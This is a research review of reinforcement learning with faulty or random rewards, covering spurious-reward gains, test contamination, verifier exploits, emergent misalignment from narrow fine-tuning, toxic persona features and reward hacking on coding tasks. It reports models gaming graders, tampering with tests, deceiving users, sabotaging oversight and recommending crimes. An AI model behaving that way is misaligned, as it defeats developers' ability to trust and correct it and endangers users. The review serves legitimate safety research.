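Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, emphasise training's tolerance for error. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. With a set probability, the error rate, they inverted every test result for all 16 answers to a problem. At error rates up to 20%, the average score on validation problems stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% reached with accurate test results, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

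Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage, so the expected advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

Both error rates equal p, so J equals 1 − 2p. At 30% errors, J is 0.4, and the signal still points the right way on average. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the model had no consistent error to exploit. They state that their controlled experiments do not cover persistent blind spots in a verifier.

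The type of error therefore explains most of the disagreement. The best evidence comes from the decimal sums, where the task, models and training method were the same. Accepting a random half of wrong answers lowered Qwen's score by about 3 points, while accepting wrong answers that contained "Certainly" lowered it by 21.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that judged whether the code would pass. The best validation score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 90.0% for clean training. With the smaller judge, rewards rose later in training while the true score fell. The trained model seems to have exploited systematic errors in the judge, but each judge had only one run, and the judges differed in how often they erred as well as in the kinds of errors they made.

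Random errors did more damage when they affected single answers than when they affected whole groups, which complicates a simple division into random and systematic errors. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4% for single answers and 89.1% for whole groups, probably because flipping the verdict on one answer changes its rank within the group.

Some systematic errors also do little harm. When Egashira and colleagues accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range, the models often failed to produce answers of that length consistently, and most runs showed only a delay. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result with incomplete Python tests, which inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems. They conclude that the outcome depends mainly on whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

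### An exploit that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues observed this process with a verifier they had tried to improve. They fine-tuned a small language model to recognise correct answers that rule-based verifiers reject. On a fixed set of such cases, it recognised 62% of correct answers, up from 49%, and was also right more often when it accepted an answer.

They then used it, together with a rule-based verifier, to train Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The model had learned to output a single "{" or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted.

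The verifier without this fine-tuning had a similar weakness. In a separate test, it accepted 23.6% of answers made up of empty symbols. Yet the model trained against it developed no such exploit and scored higher on maths benchmarks (57.3% on average, compared with 55.6%). Huang and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak to exploit this verifier. If so, a verifier that is safe for one model may fail with a more capable one, even if its error rate on a fixed set of answers stays the same.

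## Maths training with wrong answers and random rewards

The model that Rad and colleagues trained on Python problems with coin-flip verdicts barely improved. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) got a very different response from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen language model specialised for mathematics. They trained it with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which it had scored 49.4% before training.

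| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any final answer in a box, as instructed | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did, but they did little for other model families. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained substantially only from correct rewards, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only from rewards that carried information about the right answer. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues say that gains from random rewards do not reflect a real improvement in capability. Researchers still disagree about where the gains come from.

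### A habit of writing code

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the gain in accuracy came from problems where the model switched from words to code.

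To test whether code caused the improvement, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This alone raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, but it destroyed accuracy when Egashira and colleagues used it on decimal sums. The conditional advantage described by Egashira and colleagues explains the difference, because code was correlated with right answers in Qwen2.5-Math and with wrong ones in the models they trained.

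Code explains only part of the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only if the response contained no Python, the gain disappeared, but the gain on MATH-500 remained when they added the same condition to the reward for wrong answers. They suggest that training can also strengthen other useful behaviours, such as not repeating text.

The starting score also depends heavily on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the same team, reports that a meaningless prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without training, only 2 points less than the gain from random rewards. In a critique of such studies, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method should at least beat a prompt with worked examples, which needs no training, before anyone claims it improves reasoning.

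### The clipping rule

A preference for code doesn't explain why coin flips would strengthen it. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards give every answer an average advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues point to a rule called clipping. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping limits how far these updates can go. Let r be the new probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) divided by its old probability, and A the answer's advantage. Training then maximises the average of

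min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where clip keeps r within the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. Once r has passed a limit in the direction that A favours, the token stops contributing to the update.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9. Its r can never reach 1.2, because a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never blocks an increase, but it does block decreases below 0.72. Over many coin flips, the token should therefore become more probable. For a token with a probability of 0.1, clipping blocks both decreases below 0.08 and increases above 0.12, so it doesn't favour increases in the same way. Clipping could thus strengthen whatever a model already tends to do.

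When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in three different ways, code use and accuracy no longer rose reliably over 650 steps. Runs without clipping improved or got worse by chance. The 2025 version of their paper left the mechanism open, but the revised version presents clipping as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy could fall with clipping and often rose without it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary learning signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is weaker evidence than it seems because it compares only size, and a small bias in a constant direction adds up over many answers while random pushes cancel out. The accuracy results are a better reason to doubt that clipping explains the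 gains.

Chen and colleagues found that clipping made the model's answers less varied, while training without it made them more varied. Accuracy could rise in either case, so a loss of variety doesn't explain the gains on its own.

### Test problems in the pretraining data

The model's training data may also have included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each test problem and counted how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

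| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (US school competition) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (harder US competition) | 20.0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. A model that can answer incomplete problems could raise its score by recalling more answers. The results of Shao and colleagues fit this explanation. Random rewards raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, but on AIME 2025, whose questions were published after the models' pretraining data was collected, rewards not based on the correct answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to 4.5 points.

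To rule out memory, Wu and colleagues trained the model on newly generated arithmetic expressions. Correct rewards improved it steadily. Random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged its ability. They conclude that contamination, meaning test problems in the pretraining data, explains the earlier gains. But besides being new, these long calculations may benefit less than competition problems from a change of method, such as switching to code. The lack of a gain here therefore doesn't prove that the MATH-500 gain came from memory alone.

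Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's official chat template, which is fixed text placed around each question, substantially lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the score it had without the template.

### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that already answer most questions correctly. Suppose c of the G answers in a group are right. With a correct verifier, the rewards of the right answers, after subtracting the group average, add up to c(1 − c/G). Coin flips reduce this total by an amount with

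average c(G − c)/G and variance c(G − c)/(4G).

In a group of 16 answers, the variance is 1 when 8 are right and 0.44 when 14 are. This explains why strong models fluctuate less in training. It is less clear why they should improve, because random rewards remove the correct verifier's entire signal on average, however many answers are right.

Some models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family also improved. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping, before training broke down. With clipping, it improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When trained on harder problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B improved early on, while the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated.

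The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may also have seen the test problems but gained little, so contamination alone isn't enough to produce a large gain. Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination in both the base model and the teacher of the distilled Llama, so that model's results don't show that gains can occur without contamination.

### Random rewards as a probe

New problems make a cleaner test. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training and gave each 500 steps of reinforcement learning on newly generated school maths problems.

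After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped OLMo-2. By the end of pretraining, at 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3. The model then went through mid-training on selected, task-focused data. Just 5 billion tokens into this stage, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points. Since the problems were new, the model could not have memorised their answers.

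The runs behind that average differed widely. Four of the eight ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and they account for most of the gain. Across twelve versions saved during mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10. This variation might explain why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit in the finished OLMo2-7B, although they also used different problems.

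Mao and colleagues then trained two versions, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same stored answers with the same coin flips. With answers from the earlier version, average accuracy rose by 0.6 points for the earlier version and 4.5 for the later one. With answers from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. Both versions learned from the same groups, so the share of right answers in the groups can't explain why the later version gained more, and the starting weights must also matter.

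The prompt used in training also affects the result. When random tokens replaced the question but the instruction to solve a maths problem remained, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. With random tokens alone, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Picking the best run requires correct answers, so average gains are a fairer measure of what random rewards can do. Mao and colleagues treat such gains as a way to detect ability that a model has but doesn't yet use. They leave the mechanism open and accept that a model may only become more reliable at giving answers it could already find.

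### Answer keys that were partly right

Wrong answer keys are a more common problem in practice than coin-flip rewards, which were the most surprising part of the original study. For their wrong keys, Shao and colleagues used answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself that disagreed with the official ones. Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of these answers in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the official key, and sometimes the matching program had failed to recognise the same answer in another form.

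Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to every problem, compared the "wrong" answers with these lists, and used a second GPT-5 check to catch answers that differed only in form. They inspected samples by hand and revised the instructions until a fresh sample of 100 contained no mistakes. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answer keys.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems gave scores lower than training on correct keys by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. In the original study, training on wrong keys had given a MATH-500 score only 5 points lower than training on correct keys, and about 10 points higher than the reward for boxed answers. Zhu and Kang found wrong keys no better than that reward, and up to 5.6 points worse. Part of the difference may come from the settings, since Zhu and Kang's learning rate was ten times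 the one Chen and colleagues copied from the original study.

Rad and colleagues' J is negative for a problem with a wrong key, because the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts some wrong ones. The wrong keys also matched mistakes the model already tended to make, so its average reward was about two and a half times as high as with correct keys. Accuracy didn't collapse, probably because each mistake applied to only one problem, while the habit of boxing an answer helped on all of them. But when Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem, the trained model scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained one.

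Keys that were random whole numbers did much more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. A possible reason, which Zhu and Kang didn't test, is that careful work almost never produces the number in the key, so nearly all the reward goes to lucky guesses. If only one answer in a group of 16 matches, its advantage is 3.9, compared with 1 when half the group matches.

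These results overturn the claims that training on wrong answer keys works almost as well as training on right ones and that it teaches a model more than rewarding it for format. They don't overturn the coin-flip result, because a coin flip rewards all answers equally often, while a random number in the key rewards particular answers. They also don't contradict Plesner and colleagues, whose verifier made new errors each time. A wrong key repeats the same errors on every pass, like the wrong labels that image classifiers memorise.

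Zhu and Kang found that fixed wrong keys lowered scores by 1.5 points at an error rate of 10%, and by more as the rate rose. They also tried five variants of GRPO that might cope better with errors. With half the keys wrong, all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys, including one that used the true error rate, which a developer would not normally know.

### Human errors in database queries

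Zhu and Kang also studied human mistakes, using BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into SQL (a database query language). The verifier runs the model's query and the one in the answer key and compares the results. The researchers checked 600 training examples by hand, with one person correcting each example and another verifying the correction, and found errors in 372 (62%).

They trained five models, with between 32 and 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected examples. On a separately corrected test set, models scored 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. This is the most direct evidence that human errors in answer keys harm this kind of training, and it comes from models far larger than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. However, it covers only one task and a small training set, which was repeated ten times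 for each model.

### Stored answers in the middle layers

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs that training on spurious rewards had helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B recall memorised answers. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text a high probability. During training with wrong answer keys, Qwen's perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. They interpret the Qwen pattern as a shortcut from the problem to a memorised answer.

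They copied activations between the trained and untrained models to find the layers responsible, and identified layers 18 to 20. When they restored the original weights in part of these layers, accuracy on a set of MATH-500 problems they considered memorised fell from 98% to 86%. The untrained model scored 78% on the same set, so the reset removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added. Accuracy on LiveMathBench problems didn't change.

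This shows that the layers contribute to the gain, but it is weaker evidence that they retrieve stored answers. Yan and colleagues classed a problem as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but any other kind of improvement would also produce that pattern. They also treated MinervaMath as contaminated, although Qwen could complete only 0.4% of MinervaMath problems in the test by Wu and colleagues.

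In a more selective test, Yan and colleagues used a linear probe on layer 19 to flag problems that seemed memorised, and halved the activations of 50 neurons on those problems only. The probe flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had learned to solve in training, and the intervention made 19 answers wrong. The other 109 stayed right, so these neurons account for a limited part of the gain. The probe flagged none of the 130 problems from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, so the intervention was never applied to them and accuracy could not change. The test therefore doesn't show that the intervention would leave ordinary reasoning intact. Memorised answers also can't explain the gains that Mao and colleagues found on new problems.

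### A small change, mostly in formatting

Even with correct rewards, early training may mostly change how a model presents its answers. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed the features of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of GRPO. Separately trained sparse autoencoders number their features differently, which makes them hard to compare. The researchers therefore trained one autoencoder on activations pooled from 13 saved versions of the model, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. Each feature then keeps the same direction throughout, and its drift is

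Δ = average activation after training − average activation before training.

The largest drift was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, near the output. The features that grew stronger responded mostly to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the markers around formulas. Features for the objects and units in a problem grew weaker.

Du and colleagues measured strict accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if it is inside the tags that the reward requires, and lenient accuracy, which ignores the tags. To test whether the strengthened features mattered, they added those features' directions to the untrained model's activations.

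| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After GRPO | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Untrained, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Strict accuracy more than tripled, but the rise in lenient accuracy was well within the margin of error. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the share of answers with tags, so the change in tags alone would have brought strict accuracy to about 15%. Steering with these features reproduced the effect of training, while steering in random directions did not, which is good evidence that the features can cause the change in format. Doubling the steering strength reduced strict accuracy to zero.

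The true change may be larger than measured, because the autoencoder left about half the variation in the activations unexplained and the drift was measured at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its solution. Du and colleagues also found a set of features needed for arithmetic. Ablating them in the trained model cut lenient accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%, while ablating a set of formatting features changed it by less than a percentage point. Adding the arithmetic features to the untrained model recovered only a small part of the gain from training, so adding them at a fixed strength can't replace what the trained model does as it works through a problem.

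### Larger models and longer runs

Short runs exaggerate the role of formatting because formatting changes first. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the feature strengthening they measured happened in the first 50 steps. When they continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which better formatting can't explain. Prompting an untrained model with worked examples raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% reached by reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, prompting reached 45.2%, compared with 61.4% for reinforcement learning.

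The evidence about features is also weaker for larger models. Du and colleagues found similar formatting features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their ablation tests at those sizes were inconclusive. Yan and colleagues repeated their reset on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the number of correct answers to 38 selected problems fell from 15 to 1. That result supports their account within one model family, but it is little evidence about models with different pretraining data.

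Size may not be the main difference anyway. The OLMo-2 versions that Mao and colleagues compared all had 7 billion parameters, yet random rewards did almost nothing for some and had a large effect on others. A larger model could respond either way, depending on what it had learned before. The finding that wrong answer keys reduce accuracy has the best support at scale, because Zhu and Kang tested models with up to 685 billion parameters. However, they measured only accuracy and did not examine which features the errors had changed.

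## Narrow faults in training that change a language model's character

Zhu and Kang measured how much wrong answer keys hurt a model on the kind of problem it had practised. A fault in training can also change a model's behaviour on subjects absent from the training data. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and advocated enslaving humans.

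They called the effect emergent misalignment. It differs from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse directly harmful requests while its answers to open-ended questions get worse.

### Wrong advice in eight subjects

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether insecure code is a special case. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on one kind of answer in one subject.

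They tested the copies on 44 unrelated questions. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Merely expressing a wish for more power did not count.

Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one of eight subjects made it broadly misaligned, and training it on correct answers in the same subjects did not. One copy, trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, told a user who needed quick money to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. The effects were similar in size across all eight subjects, including maths, where a wrong answer usually hurts nobody, so the wrong answers don't need to be dangerous in themselves.

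Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The scoring may partly explain this, because training on obvious errors led to more satirical answers, which the grader excluded as incoherent. Still, human reviewers are most likely to miss the subtle errors.

Safety training made little difference to these results. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

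Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, yet the model developed the broader behaviour without any examples to copy. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already represented the behaviour. The written reasoning of o3-mini often refers to its role as ChatGPT, but after this training it sometimes referred to other characters, such as a "bad boy persona".

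### A feature for a toxic persona

Wang and colleagues next looked for features that changed during fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using part of the model's pretraining data, and obtained 2.1 million features. Then they proceeded in three steps:

- They measured each feature's average activation on the 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 candidates from among those that had risen most.
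- They steered the original GPT-4o along each candidate's direction and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
- They read the texts that activated these ten most strongly.

The most effective feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreak prompts that ask a model to play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. It grew stronger in training. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. These results show both that the feature can be read from the model's activations and that it affects the model's behaviour, while few of the earlier cases have evidence of both.

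The rise in this feature also separated every misaligned copy from every aligned one. This result is a little less impressive because the researchers had ranked the features by how much they rose in nine of the misaligned copies, but the feature rose in the other misaligned copies too.

The toxic persona is only part of the mechanism. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm and had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned copy's pattern of bad behaviour matched any single feature.

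### Why the change is broad

Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters, including unpleasant ones. When the model is later trained on wrong answers, strengthening a character that would often give such answers is an easy way to lower the loss. The model then also takes on that character's other habits.

Training data about code alone could favour a malicious character. Suppose the model's answers could come from a careful programmer, someone who is careless only with code, or someone malicious, and that pretraining gives these characters weights of 1,000, 1 and 10. The careful programmer writes insecure code 1% of the time, and the other two write it 50% of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the weights of the careless and malicious characters by 50, relative to the careful one. After three examples, the weights are 1,000, 125,000 and 1,250,000.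 The malicious character is still ten times as likely as the careless one because both write insecure code at the same rate.

Two findings fit the idea that a model's earlier training determines which explanation of the fine-tuning data it learns, although a network doesn't hold a list of characters with weights. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varied across test questions, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a version of the model that had learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

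A narrow solution may still exist, though ordinary training tends not to find it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* describes work by Soligo and colleagues that used a Kullback-Leibler penalty, as in training on human ratings, to find fine-tuning directions without the broad effect.

Other researchers explain the effect by the overlap between features in a layer, without referring to characters. Minegishi and colleagues found that fine-tuning data were more likely to cause emergent misalignment if their features lay close to toxic ones. On this account, strengthening one feature partly activates its neighbours. The overlap could also help explain Woodruff's finding that training on purely aesthetic preferences produced emergent misalignment. A taste in art seems to be poor evidence of malice, although a model might have learned from its pretraining text to associate certain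 tastes with certain characters.

### How much bad data, and how to repair the model

In the experiments described so far, every training answer was wrong. Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it took 75%. They warn that smaller shares could also be enough, since earlier studies changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of deliberately poisoned data.

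The toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, while the test for misalignment still gave 0%. Monitoring the feature could therefore warn developers before the behaviour appears. But they would have to know which feature to monitor, and Wang and colleagues found theirs by starting from an already known behaviour.

The copy of GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code became almost fully aligned again after training on only about 120 examples of secure code, and just 0.1% of its test answers still counted as misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. In a broader test, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal even after more training.

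The copy repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the copy repaired with secure code. The calculation above suggests why. Correct health advice is evidence against a malicious character, who would often give bad advice, but a character who is careless only with code would give correct advice too, so that character's weight stays high.

Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and reported improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover.

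Developers can also try to find the harmful examples and remove them. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, rank training examples by their effect on a chosen direction v in the activations, such as one for "evil". A cheap approximation to their method scores an example with question x and training answer y as

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where a stands for the activations and y′ is the answer the model would currently give. The score is high if the training answer contains much more of the trait than the model's own answer. An example that only repeats what the model would have written anyway scores zero and has little to teach it.

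Kowal and colleagues tested this kind of ranking on datasets in which half the examples were bad, including one of school maths solutions with mistakes. When they removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained the model, its "evil" score fell substantially on every dataset. The method also worked for sycophancy. Some bad examples had a much larger effect than others, so the number of errors is a poor guide to the harm they do.

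### Persona features and web text

OpenAI's experiments used a model that outsiders can't inspect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and another on harmless answers in the same subject. For each feature i they then computed

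Δᵢ = average activation in the harmful copy − average activation in the harmless copy.

Because both copies had studied the same subject, features for medicine or law should largely cancel out.

Every copy answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and answers below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence counted as misaligned. Misaligned answers made up 17% to 35% of each harmful copy's answers and at most 0.4% of each harmless copy's. Features for jailbreak roles, sarcasm and manipulation had grown stronger in the harmful copies, while features for refusal, safety and the assistant's identity had grown weaker.

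Vetter and colleagues picked about 30 promising features per model and steered the harmless copies with them. One in five caused misalignment. The strongest, a feature in Gemma 3 27B that responds to requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant, produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with 35% from fine-tuning the same model. The strongest features in Llama and Qwen produced 25% and 16%. Randomly chosen features almost never caused misalignment, so the effect did not come simply from disturbing the activations.

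How much a feature rose during fine-tuning did not predict how well it worked for steering. Subtracting a feature that caused misalignment also didn't always remove the misalignment. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the most effective feature failed to repair the harmful copies in all three subjects. Strengthening a suppressed feature sometimes worked better. In Llama, strengthening a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers after medical training from 23% to 2%.

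To see what kind of text these features might come from, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so the ranking can't establish that such documents created the features.

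To test whether fine-tuning on these documents causes misalignment, the researchers paired each selected document with a matching question and presented the text as the assistant's answer. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents.

| Fine-tuning data for Gemma 3 27B | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 35.0% | 5.4% |
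| Selected web documents as answers | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| AI-written answers based on those documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The human-written text mostly made the model incoherent. In a related test with unedited documents, training strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases but did not reliably make the models misaligned.

The content of the documents mattered too. When GPT-4o-mini based its questions and answers on random web pages, only 4.0% of Gemma's answers were misaligned. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character the model has already learned to the role of assistant, rather than teach it a new one. This would require training text that looks like an assistant's answers. They haven't separated this explanation from the possibility that the effect comes from AI-written phrasing. Human annotators already write answers in the style of an assistant for fine-tuning,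 so a test could use their mistakes instead of deliberately harmful answers. It would show whether emergent misalignment is a realistic result of ordinary human error.

In a position paper cited by Vetter and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues call the usual eight-question test unrealistic and sensitive to its thresholds. In another study with the same test, two human annotators agreed with the AI judge on 91% and 93% of answers. This agreement supports the individual scores, but it doesn't show that eight questions cover a broad range of a model's behaviour.

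### Cheating on coding tasks

Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a fault in the grader instead of doing the task, is a more natural source of bad training examples than deliberately wrong advice. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% for misalignment on the main test. But these models deceived users more, made up more facts and were more likely to sabotage oversight, and their toxic persona feature was more active.

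MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported broader damage in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this work found that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers did not intend can lead to emergent misalignment. The two results may differ because cheating changes a model's general behaviour more in some training set-ups than in others, but the studies also used different tests.

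Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tracked the features of two small models as they learned to cheat. The models were trained on programming problems and could tamper with the tests that scored them, although no prompt suggested it. At first they often tried to cheat and failed, so they went back to solving the problems. When correct solutions remained rare, they returned to cheating and succeeded. When the problems were easier, one of the models kept solving them honestly. Limiting how many correct solutions counted in each update made both models cheat sooner.

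Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences on everyday subjects, one describing an illegitimate shortcut and the other not, and took the difference between the models' average activations on the two sets. The resulting direction separated cheating attempts from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions such as formality. Training barely changed this direction (the cosine similarity between the original and the one computed after training was at least 0.99), but it made the model activate the direction more often.

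This is the same pattern as with the persona features, though the evidence that the model uses the shortcut direction is weaker. A cheating answer contains different text from an honest one, so its activations could point along the shortcut direction even if that direction plays no part in the decision to cheat. Wu and Tang reduced cheating by lowering the reward of answers with high shortcut scores, so the score is useful for detecting cheating whether or not the direction affects the model's behavior.

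### Changing the framing of the exploit

If the damage comes from what bad behaviour implies about the assistant's character, changing that implication should reduce the damage. Inoculation prompting does this by stating in the training prompts that the behaviour is wanted or allowed. The model still learns the behaviour, but the behaviour no longer goes against its instructions.

The calculation with three characters gives the same answer. Suppose the training answers are identical to those in the harmful case, but the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class on security. The careful programmer would now write that code as readily as the malicious character would, so each example multiplies all the weights by the same factor and their ratios stay at 1,000 to 1 to 10.

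Højmark and colleagues describe the method as a partial remedy that narrows the gap between what developers intend and what they reward, but can still lead to unwanted generalisation. They cite Dubiński and colleagues, who found that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until something in the prompt triggers it. A treated model may therefore pass an ordinary test and still misbehave in particular contexts. Developers also have to add the framing before training, so they must already suspect that the reward has a fault.

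### Whether o3 follows its grader

A model could also respond to faulty rewards by learning to work out what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows their intentions. Researchers could tell two such goals apart in CoinRun by moving the coin, but Højmark and colleagues had to change the model's belief about what the grader rewards.

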